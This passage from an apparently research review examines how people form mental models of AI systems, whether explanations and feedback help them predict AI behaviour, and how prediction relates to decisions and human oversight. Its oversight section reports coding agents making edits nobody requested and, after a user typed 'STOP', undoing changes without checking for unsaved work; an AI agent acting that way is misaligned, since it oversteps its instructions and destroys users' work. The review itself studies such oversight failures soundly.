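The surveyed engineers found the agent's reasoning useful for checking its work, but often too long or too technical. One engineer found it a nuisance when the agent's output was correct, but important when there were errors. The survey collected opinions and did not test whether the engineers could predict what the agent would do. Engineers who read the reasoning only after a mistake are using it to diagnose that mistake, which may not help them much in anticipating the next one.

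### Explanations that are themselves wrong

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when explanations don't match the system's reasons. Their tool answered yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone cut an orange on a plate. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and scored the actions, objects and locations the tool had detected there.

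The 160 online participants formed four groups. One worked without the AI's answers, one saw the answers alone, one saw them with the real explanations, and one saw them with explanations taken from other questions. All three AI groups saw the same answers, which were right 80% of the time. Participants first used the tool to answer 20 questions. The three AI groups then predicted its answers to 20 questions about new videos, without seeing any explanations.

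People with the real explanations made the fewest errors on the first task. People with the wrong explanations made more errors than people who saw only the AI's answers, and they agreed with the AI less often, even though its answers were just as good. But the three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the AI or in how accurate they thought it was.

One possible reason is that people used the explanations to find things in the videos. A marker at the right moment lets someone check an answer quickly, but a misplaced one may lead them to reject a correct answer. In either case, they learn little about how the tool will behave on a new video.

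The prediction test may also have been too weak to detect a difference. Participants had seen the tool make only four mistakes. They could also predict its answers by watching the new videos and answering the questions themselves (the task-solving shortcut). If the tool was right as often as before, someone who answered every question correctly would match its answers on 16 of the 20 questions.

When people can't solve the task themselves, wrong explanations clearly harm prediction, as Baer and colleagues found with misplaced heatmaps. Colin and colleagues found that standard scores of a heatmap's faithfulness did not predict whether it would help, but they compared methods whose heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, while Baer and colleagues changed only the heatmap's position. The two findings are compatible because faithfulness can matter a great deal and still be a poor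 basis for choosing between methods that differ in other ways.

### Confidence scores and wording that signals doubt

Confidence scores did not significantly improve predictions in either of the studies above that tested them. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, the bar charts showed only Vicki's top five confidence values, which contained little useful information. A program trained on those five values predicted success or failure with 61% accuracy, barely better than the 58% from always predicting success. A program trained on the values for all 1,000 possible answers, too many for most people to read in a chart, reached 81%.

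Alqaraawi and colleagues also gave half their participants the system's ten highest scores for each example photograph. They could not show scores for the test photographs, because those would have given away the answers. This limits what a prediction test can show about confidence scores, which in ordinary use come with the answer and are meant to help people judge whether it is right.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* uses two measures to study how well people judge a language model's answers. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and readers give it 85%, the gap is 25 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who gives every answer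 a 70% chance of being right may be correct on average but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

In experiments that Mark Steyvers and colleagues published in 2025, people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence. Wording can therefore help people see which answers are likely to be wrong, but only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The experiments don't show that people could predict which questions the model will get wrong before seeing its answers.

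In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024), 130 people monitored a program that sorted images. One version gave high confidence scores whether it was right or wrong, while the other's scores were closer to its accuracy. People performed better with the second version, but they could have done so just by checking the low-confidence cases, without learning which kinds of image the program tended to get wrong.

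*Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, by Parakh, Bowers and Feigh at Georgia Tech, describes a planned study that could show whether seeing an AI agent's confidence helps people understand how it behaves. Each player in a game will send aircraft to attack or defend on the advice of two AI agents, and half the players will see how confident each agent is in its advice. After every round, all players will answer questions about the agents, such as whether the agents' mistakes follow a pattern. The paper gives hypotheses but no results.

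The design also scores how often players accept high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. A player could get a perfect score by following the displayed number, so the questions about patterns will be better evidence of what players have learned.

### Practice, examples and replays

Vicki became much easier to predict after practice with feedback. After each practice prediction, some participants learned what Vicki had done. In the test that followed, they predicted its successes and failures with about 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for people who had no feedback. For its exact answers, accuracy was 51% with feedback and 21% without.

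Part of the 30-point gain on exact answers came from learning which answers Vicki tended to give. For example, it usually answered "What time is it?" with something like "daytime" instead of a clock time. Someone who always gave Vicki's most common answer to their question would have scored 31%. The other 20 points must have come from connecting its answers with what was in the pictures. But each person practiced and was tested on just one question, so the study doesn't show whether they could have predicted Vicki's answers to other questions.

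Feedback doesn't always help this much. In Glasgow and colleagues' study, people who saw only the photographs still predicted the classifier poorly after feedback on dozens of them. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, everyone had 20 practice trials with feedback, but only the group with fully correct heatmaps did clearly better than chance during practice. Vicki's habits were easy to notice from its answers alone, but in the experiment with curves, people who didn't know where to look had little chance of finding the rule, however much feedback they got.

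People can also learn something from examples without feedback on their own predictions. Colin and colleagues' baseline group, which saw only photographs and the system's answers, improved from 70% to 79% on the leaves over three rounds. On the foxes, it scored 59% in both the first and last rounds.

#### Replaying one's own sessions

People who use coding agents could learn about them by seeing how several would handle the same work. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) introduces a system that replays a recorded coding session with a different agent. A language model plays the user, working from a list of what the real user wanted, what they accepted or rejected, and what prompted each request. The list lets it respond when the new agent acts differently from the original.

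In the user study, 16 people each supplied one of their own sessions and predicted how three agents would rank. They then read replays of up to three turns each, without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice. On average, the smaller models placed better than people had predicted, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol placed worse.

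Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated rankings would differ in about 13 of 16 cases and put different agents first in about 11. The participants' expectations therefore predicted their later rankings about as well as random guesses would. Their mental models may have been poor, or three turns may have been too few to rank the agents reliably.

The evidence that the replays improved participants' mental models is mostly self-reported. Fifteen of the 16 participants felt the replays had taught them something new, and 14 thought the replays would help them decide how to work with agents. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. But the study had no comparison group, and participants did not predict how the agents would behave in another session.

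Replays can also mislead. In a separate check on 89 recorded sessions, the simulated user made a request that the real user had never made in about half of the replays. A lesson from one session also may not apply to the next. When Kim and colleagues replayed 58 sessions with five models, GPT-6 Sol ranked first in sessions where none of the user's requests had depended on what happened during the session, and fourth where some had.

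### Model cards and other disclosures

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model, usually covering its intended use, performance and known limits. None of the experiments above tested whether reading a model card helps people predict the model. This would be simple to test. Half the participants would read the card, and everyone would predict the model's answers to some questions that the card is relevant to and some that it isn't. If reading the card improved predictions only on the relevant questions, the improvement would probably come from the card's contents and not from extra care or motivation.

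The closest evidence comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), which tested descriptions telling people how well an AI system performed on particular kinds of case, such as a group of similar birds that it often confused. Across three tasks involving fake reviews, satellite images and birds, the descriptions sometimes helped people and AI reach more accurate decisions together, partly by helping people spot the AI's failures.

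These experiments tested people's mental models only indirectly, through their decisions. People who knew more about how the AI performed relied on it more in general. This helps when the AI is better than they are, but it could also mean they accept more of its mistakes.

A typical model card is also probably less helpful than these descriptions. People saw the descriptions while they worked on relevant cases, whereas a model card's reader has to remember it and recognize when it applies. Many cards include an overall accuracy figure, which doesn't show which cases the model gets wrong. A disclosure also needs to be accurate, because people may keep believing a false one after using the model, as in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*.

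### Why some interventions help and others don't

The gains vary too much for a single average to be useful. The table lists the main results from tests that scored people's predictions. The result for Colin and colleagues is from the best of six heatmap methods after the last round, so it probably overstates the gain a developer should expect from a method chosen in advance.

| Intervention | What people predicted | Participants | Change, in percentage points |
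|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with feedback (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Exact answers about photographs | 280 in the whole study | +30 |
| Heatmaps (Colin and colleagues) | Husky or wolf | About 30 per group | +21 |
| Practice with feedback (Chandrasekaran and colleagues) | Success or failure on photographs | 280 in the whole study | +13 |
| LIME (*Evaluating Explainable AI*) | Income over $50,000 | 32 in the whole study | +11 |
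| Heatmaps (Colin and colleagues) | Leaf family | About 30 per group | +8 |
| Heatmaps (Alqaraawi and colleagues) | Detection of cats and horses | 32 per group | +6 |
| Heatmaps (Colin and colleagues) | Red fox or kit fox | About 30 per group | +4, not significant |
| GPT-4's own explanations (Hong and Roth) | Yes-or-no answers | 28 | +2, could be chance |

Interventions tend to help when they supply the fact that people are missing. The husky classifier had one simple flaw, which a heatmap showed. LIME's weights for age or education also apply to the next person in the income data, because every record has the same fields. Its weights for the words in one movie review are less useful, because the next review will use different words. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants predicted the model's apartment prices best when it used only two features and they could see the weights, because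 this showed them the whole rule.

Some failures clearly result from the explanations and not from small samples. In one question from *Evaluating Explainable AI*, three words of a positive film review were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the model's answer switched to negative. Anchor's rule for a positive answer required only the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME had given small weights to all three changed words, which suggested that the answer would stay the same. Only seven of 13 predictions were right.

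In other cases, the test is more likely to be the problem. Nourani and colleagues' participants could answer the questions themselves, which would hide most differences in what they knew about the tool. Alqaraawi and colleagues left out photographs on which the system's score was very high or close to its threshold, because pilot participants had found the system's output easy to predict when the score was very high and almost impossible to predict when it was near the threshold. This is a reasonable way to make a test sensitive, but it means 61% is not an estimate of how well people would predict the system in ordinary use.

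Small samples also explain some of the uncertainty. Participants' scores in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 32 people in each group, a study like this has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 8 points or more. It would usually miss a gain of 3 or 4 points, which could still be worth having if the explanation took no extra effort to provide. The results for the foxes and for most of the methods in *Evaluating Explainable AI* have the same limitation.

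A result that is "not significant" may only mean that the study was too small. Researchers can plan for this by deciding beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter. Baer and colleagues did this, so they could rule out a 10-point drop between their two least accurate kinds of heatmap, which is evidence that the effect is small or absent.

The evidence is weakest on who benefits. *Evaluating Explainable AI* tested students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, Alqaraawi and colleagues tested people with technical backgrounds, and Colin and colleagues tested online workers without measuring their expertise. Differences between these studies' results could come from the people, the systems or the explanations. Even similar people can respond very differently to the same explanation, as Baer and colleagues' participants did. An average gain of 10 points could mean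 that everyone learned a little, or that a few people worked out the rule and the rest learned nothing. A company that wants all its users to understand a system should therefore look at how many pass a prediction test, as well as the average score.

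## Does better prediction lead to better decisions?

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesized that a better mental model improves performance. The evidence for this is strongest for knowing when an AI system is wrong. Predicting the system's output is less clearly useful. In one large experiment, the people who predicted a model best made decisions about as good as everyone else's, and they came closest to repeating the model's biggest mistake.

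### Steering a music recommender

After their lessons on the AuPair radio service, the participants in Kulesza and colleagues' study used it on their own for several days. They could rate songs, say what was wrong with a song, or tell a station to prefer or avoid music that fitted a description such as "garage rock". Six questions tested their understanding. Right answers added points and wrong answers subtracted them, in proportion to the participant's confidence, so scores ran from −24 (always sure and always wrong) to +24.

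Only the listener can judge whether a station plays the right music, so the researchers asked participants how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. The extra lesson on how AuPair worked had improved participants' understanding but did not make them significantly more satisfied. Participants' final understanding scores did not predict their satisfaction either.

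Improvement between the first and fifth days was a slightly better predictor. People whose scores rose more were more likely to say the effort had been worthwhile, but this accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction was about as weak and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). People who improved more also spent less time on the service, which Kulesza and colleagues took as a sign that they steered it more efficiently. But the measure included time spent listening, so these people may have just listened to less music. Some participants also complained that the library lacked the music they wanted, which a better understanding of the system could not fix.

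Rismani and colleagues recorded how people steered their writing assistant, instead of relying on ratings. Users could request suggestions, edit them, and type instructions about what the assistant should write. People who had watched the video on how the assistant worked did none of these things significantly more often than people who had learned only how to use it, though a few wrote more detailed instructions. In interviews, both groups said they chose suggestions that fitted their style and the sentence they were writing, which requires no knowledge of how the assistant produces them.

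### Learning when an AI system errs

The best evidence for a link comes from a game in which the only way to make money is to learn an AI system's error boundary. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had online workers check objects on an assembly line with the help of an AI system called Marvin. Each round had four steps:

1. An object appears, such as a small red circle.
2. Marvin recommends whether to label it defective.
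3. The player accepts the recommendation or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer.
4. The player sees the result. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and computing earns nothing.

The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players could not judge the objects for themselves. They could learn only when to trust Marvin. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

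4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 80%.

One player's record shows how a mental model of this boundary can develop. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began overriding Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Several losses later, the player began overriding Marvin on the blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds, the player had worked out that color was irrelevant and made no more mistakes.

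Players' choices generally improved with practice. They earned more when the error boundary was simple, covering only small circles, for example, than when it had two parts, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more features.

Randomness made the boundary harder to learn. When Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects inside the boundary but never outside it, players still improved over time. But when it was wrong on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside, only about half of the players chose correctly, even after practice. The payments may have contributed, because accepting advice on an object outside the boundary now earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16) instead of 4. Players therefore had less to gain from learning the boundary.

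Bansal and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that replacing an AI system with a more accurate one can make people's decisions worse. This can happen if the new version errs in cases where users have learned to trust the old one.

The game shows that knowledge of errors can improve decisions, but this knowledge mattered more in the game than it would elsewhere, because players had no expertise of their own and checking an answer cost them only the chance to earn 4 cents. The researchers also inferred players' mental models from their choices instead of measuring them separately. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless workers, which may also have removed some who tried but failed to learn.

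#### A more accurate belief can earn less

Even in this game, the player with the more accurate mental model does not always earn more. Suppose a player sees 80 objects, 10 of each combination of size (small or large), color (red or blue) and shape (circle or square). Marvin gets the 20 small circles wrong. The table shows what players with different beliefs would earn.

| When the player thinks Marvin errs | Objects the player is right about | Earnings |
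|---|---|---|
| On small circles (correct) | 100% | $2.40 |
| On all small objects | 75% | $1.60 |
| On small red circles only | 87.5% | $0.80 |
| Never | 75% | −$0.80 |

The player who distrusts Marvin only on small red circles is right about more objects than one who distrusts it on all small objects, but earns half as much. The first player loses 16 cents on each of the ten wrong answers they accept, while the second gives up only 4 cents on each of 20 unnecessary checks. The second player also earns far more than one who always trusts Marvin, although both are right about 75% of the objects.

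### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured prediction and decisions in the same people. Across four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw a "clear" model, which showed the weight it gave to each feature, and others saw a "black box", which showed only its estimates. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same estimates, so only the model's presentation differed.

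In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would estimate for each apartment, saw its actual estimate, and then gave their own price. The researchers used these answers to measure three outcomes.

People with the clear two-feature model predicted its output most accurately. Their average error was $129,000 smaller than the worst group's, for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million on average.

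On ten ordinary apartments, people would have estimated prices more accurately by copying the model. Those shown the clear two-feature model did not follow it significantly more closely than those shown the eight-feature black box followed theirs (p = 0.5). The groups' own price estimates were also about equally accurate, with average errors that differed by at most $16,000. The large differences in how well people predicted the model therefore made almost no difference to their decisions.

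**Catching its mistakes.** The last two apartments had unusual layouts, and the model overvalued them because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. One had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet, and the model's estimate was $1.5 million. People with a clear model corrected this estimate less than people with a black box did (p = 0.003). Those with the clear two-feature model barely corrected it, giving an average price of $1.48 million.

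A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had much the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and clear models no longer made them worse at catching mistakes. This change in procedure gave the researchers two possible explanations for the earlier results.

One explanation was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess at the model's estimate while they set their own price. Someone who predicted the model well therefore had an inflated price on the screen. People with a black box tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, and this mistake may have helped them price the apartment. The other explanation was that the details of a clear model distracted people from the apartment.

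Participants in the fourth experiment weren't asked to guess the model's estimate, but those with a clear model still corrected its mistakes less. Anchoring on their own guesses therefore can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved corrections overall, and among those who saw it, people with a clear model no longer did worse.

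Understanding a model made people worse at catching its errors on only a few odd apartments, in tests with simple models and laypeople, and a short warning was enough to prevent this. These results therefore don't show that the harm is general. There is stronger evidence that understanding the model didn't help on ordinary apartments, since all three experiments that tested this found no benefit.

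### The same explanations in two tasks

A developer might use a prediction test to choose between two kinds of explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether such a test would identify the kind that leads to better decisions. The study used a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

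In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers from these explanations. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
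| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations, but people caught many more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. An average over all decisions would also have hidden this difference. Because the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the figures in the table average about 74% correct decisions with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists. Asking people which explanation they preferred would have been misleading, because those making decisions preferred ingredient lists, with which they caught fewer errors.

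Explanations as a whole improved decisions. People decided correctly 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with only its answers, and 74% with its answers and explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results.

The study's prediction test was weak, however. Participants saw the true fat content of each plate, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have scored 75%, well above the actual average of 64%. Different people also did the prediction and decision tasks. The study therefore shows that a prediction test can miss a difference that matters for decisions, but it does not show that people who predict an AI well are bad at deciding when to trust it.

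The researchers think the tasks differ in how much attention people pay to the explanation. People who have to predict an AI from its explanation must study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer. A small follow-up study fits this account: eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

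### Why good predictors can make bad decisions

Once an AI system has given its answer, the user has to decide whether to accept it rather than predict it. To do that, they also need some idea of what the right answer is. For example, a buyer who knows that a model adds $350,000 for each bathroom can predict exactly what price it will give a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. But they will notice that the price is too high only if they also ask whether a third bathroom adds that much value to such a small apartment.

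*Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) distinguishes between understanding the subject, understanding how the AI processes information, and knowing where the person's abilities and the AI's complement each other. It warns that people's mental models may gradually come to match the AI, which would lead them to rely on it too much. Someone who had learned to think like the AI would predict it very well but catch none of its errors. The paper is theoretical, but Glasgow and colleagues' results hint at this effect. Their participants who saw photographs that the classifier treated as similar became better at predicting it, while their own labels became slightly less accurate.

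Users also have limited attention, and understanding a system does not guarantee that they will check its work. Rismani and colleagues' assistant put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions, chosen at random. Users could not work out which two from knowing how the assistant worked, so they had to read the suggestions carefully. Those who had watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters had more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers' ratings of relevance, flow and tone did not differ between the groups.

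The evidence that the video caused this harm is modest. Each group had only 24 people, and an eight-person pilot had suggested the opposite. The group that saw the longer video also included fewer native English speakers (42% compared with 67%), although the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. They had expected the video to reduce errors, but there was no evidence that it did.

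People can make better decisions without getting better at predicting the AI. In Nourani and colleagues' study of cooking videos, accurate explanations reduced people's errors but did not improve their predictions of the AI, so a prediction test would not have detected the benefit.

### Telling people where the AI is likely to be wrong

If knowledge of errors matters most, developers could give it to users directly. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 people who judged whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The others saw answers from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One of these groups saw only the answers, while the rest also saw either the AI's overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or its accuracy on similar people.

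To estimate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be wrong, but the tree was right only 66% of the time. They also chose the test cases so that the AI made eight errors in 40 answers. The confidence and accuracy figures were a useful warning for only four of those errors and were misleadingly high for the other four.

Even so, people who received information about the AI's performance made better decisions than people who didn't. The AI's confidence scores and its accuracy on similar people both helped them tell when to trust it, and the accuracy figures seemed slightly more helpful. The researchers measured understanding with ratings instead of predictions, so the study doesn't show whether people learned where the AI fails. They may have just followed the number on the screen, which would help only while it was displayed.

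*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies that also looked at how people respond when an AI is wrong. In one study, seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy, while adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. On the same kind of task, people who saw a language model's explanations tended to accept correct answers but were the least likely to reject wrong ones. People who saw the AI's probabilities were the most likely to reject wrong answers. These differences were not statistically significant, and on another task, people who saw explanations did best at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. The researchers recommend scoring people's responses to correct and incorrect answers separately, since good judgment and a general tendency to agree with the AI can produce the same average score.

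### When prediction accuracy can be used as a proxy

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, but call the ability to predict an AI "a minimal requirement". This is reasonable for their experiment, where participants had no other way to work out the answers. If an explanation didn't help them predict the AI, they probably learned little about the AI from it. The cooking-video study suggests that the requirement doesn't hold when an explanation also helps people check the answer itself.

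Prediction accuracy is most useful as a proxy for decision quality when people have to act before they see what the system does. For example, a programmer who correctly predicts that a coding agent will open a password file can move the file first. Choosing which jobs to give an agent and how to word an instruction also depend directly on predictions. Accuracy on a test is a useful proxy for the quality of these decisions if the test includes risky cases as well as routine ones.

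When people see the system's answer before they decide, a better test is to ask them whether that answer is right. The scores should count missed errors and false alarms separately and weight them by how serious they are, as the payments in the Marvin game did. A company should also test people with the knowledge and time they would have at work. It should let them ignore the explanations if they could do so on the job, because otherwise the test measures what they can do when they are made to pay attention.

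Researchers should check even a well-designed prediction test against decisions at least once for a given system and kind of user. They could randomly assign people to different explanations, have some predict what the system will do and others make decisions with it, and see whether the explanations that most improve predictions also help people catch the most errors. Using separate groups would prevent the act of predicting from influencing people's decisions, which may have happened in the apartment-price experiment. If the rankings match, developers could use the easier prediction test to compare similar explanations of that system. If the rankings differ, as they did in the experiment with plates of food, developers should measure decisions directly.

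## Is predicting behavior the right target for oversight?

A person who oversees an AI system is responsible for keeping it from doing harm. They may have to decide whether to deploy the system and for which jobs, notice when something goes wrong, and step in. Deciding on deployment depends heavily on prediction, because nobody has yet seen the system do the job. To notice trouble, the overseer needs some idea of what behavior to expect and what counts as bad. To step in, they need to know how the controls work, such as what a stop button halts and what it leaves running.

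In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) studied how people handled these tasks when coding agents went wrong, using 30 cases reconstructed from public reports about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. Users noticed the problem only after it had caused damage in 16 cases, during the action in nine, and after it but before it had further effects in five. Nobody reported noticing beforehand, partly because Yan included only cases where an action or a change had real consequences, which excluded users who foresaw a problem and prevented it.

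Attempts to step in fully contained the problem in six cases and failed completely in eight. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to undo its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work. Yan selected well-documented cases, so the counts don't show how common such failures are.

### What effective oversight takes

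*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have enough power over the system or its effects (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), control over their own actions (self-control), and the intention to reduce risk (fitting intentions).

Someone who predicts a system perfectly can still fail to meet the other three conditions. Their stop button may not work. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that their mind wanders. If they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may let a bad decision stand because they doubt they can justify changing it.

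Accurate expectations can make people less attentive. An overseer who correctly expects a system to work almost every time has good reason to look at something else, and a long run without trouble can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the overseer's job and recommends stimulating work and some autonomy.

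The knowledge condition also covers more than the system's outputs. An overseer should know what state the system is in, what the risks are, how to intervene, what each intervention will do and which result would be best. They need only enough of this knowledge to reduce the risk.

Asking overseers whether they feel well informed is a poor way to check whether they are. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one. Their ratings may partly have reflected how much they could do.

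### What the EU AI Act asks people to understand

Under Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, AI systems classed as high-risk must be transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables them, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

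- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not list predicting a system's outputs among the abilities that human overseers need. But overseers must be able to notice unexpected performance, which requires some idea of what to expect, so the requirement implies that they can predict outputs at least roughly. Article 14 sets no test for whether an overseer understands enough. A provider could use a prediction test as evidence that its instructions work, provided the test included malfunctions as well as normal operation.

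These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late. It also relaxed a separate duty on staff training, so companies now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

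### The case for prediction

Users' predictions can be checked against what a system does, so a prediction test can show that users misunderstand the system even if they and its developer are satisfied with it. This makes understanding hard to fake, because a well-written explanation may make people more confident but improves their predictions only if it gives them true information about the system or the task.

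People can also act on a prediction before any harm occurs. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel. They care more about whether anyone could have anticipated the failure than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. If the sender had known the robot would fail on that route, they could have sent the parcel another way. Zhou and colleagues make similar arguments about safety, control and legal liability, which often depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. They would prioritize predictability over performance.

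Zhou and colleagues' main example is six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One struggles on winding roads and another in fog. Two are affected by both, and the last two fail in no simple pattern. To simplify, suppose there are eight equally common kinds of journey, and one car succeeds on all five straight routes and fails on all three winding ones. A dispatcher who knows this can use the car on straight routes without failures. If the failures had no visible pattern, the dispatcher would have to accept three failures in every eight journeys or not use the car. Zhou and colleagues use the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which people can predict that a system will work.

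They define unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor of a given kind can achieve:

unpredictability = minimum, over the allowed predictors, of the average score S(forecast, outcome)

Here, S can be the Brier score, with a successful journey coded as 1 and a failed one as 0. For the car that fails only on winding roads, a predictor given the shape of the road gets a perfect score of 0. For the car with no pattern, the best forecast is a constant 62.5%, which scores 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23, on average. Unpredictability therefore depends on the predictor, since a program trained on thousands of journeys might find a pattern that no dispatcher would see. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models' scores can be predicted, adapts this definition by averaging over a fixed set of test questions.

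Zhou and colleagues want people to predict whether an output will be valid, for example correct or safe, but not necessarily what it will be. They consider anticipating every step impractical and perhaps undesirable, since people often want AI to produce something they could not have produced themselves. Predicting validity is therefore more useful for oversight than ordinary forward simulation. In the apartment-price experiments, people who predicted the model's output well made no better use of it, but players in the Marvin game earned more once they had learned where the AI failed.

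Predictability alone is not enough. A car that fails on every journey is perfectly predictable, so Zhou and colleagues want developers to balance predictability against validity. They also note that the overseer does not have to make the predictions. The system can estimate its own chance of success, or a separate program can learn to estimate it from the system's record.

### Harms too rare to affect the score

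Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions and five of them are harmful. An overseer who always expects normal behavior is right 99.5% of the time but foresees none of the harm. A second overseer foresees four of the five harmful actions but also raises 20 false alarms, and so is right 97.9% of the time. The second overseer is more useful but has the lower accuracy.

A better scoring rule corrects the ranking. If missing a harmful action counts as much as 100 false alarms, the overseer who expects no harm gets 500 penalty points and the other gets 120. A tester could instead use equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions. If both performed as before, the first would score 50% and the second about 89%. However, this kind of test may overstate how accurate people would be at work, because they are likely to be more alert when half the actions are harmful than when almost none are.

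Both remedies require examples of the harm. A developer who has never seen an agent delete a customer's database has no such cases to add. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a statistical alternative. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in several thousand tries. The researchers estimate this probability for each request in a test, then use the ten riskiest requests to forecast the highest probability that will occur when the model receives many more requests.

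The forecast assumes that the highest probability of a harmful answer, *p*, grows with the number of requests, *n*, according to a power law:

−log *p* = *c* / *n*^*k*

The constants *c* and *k* come from the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −log *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.05 at 100,000 requests, which means a 13% chance. The developer can therefore predict a serious risk even if every answer in the test was harmless.

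Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A forecast within that margin could put a true risk of 1% anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Their forecasts of the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they give developers false confidence.

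Such a forecast can help a developer decide whether to release a model or add safeguards first. But an overseer can't use it to identify which request will cause the harm, so someone still has to watch for it.

### New conditions

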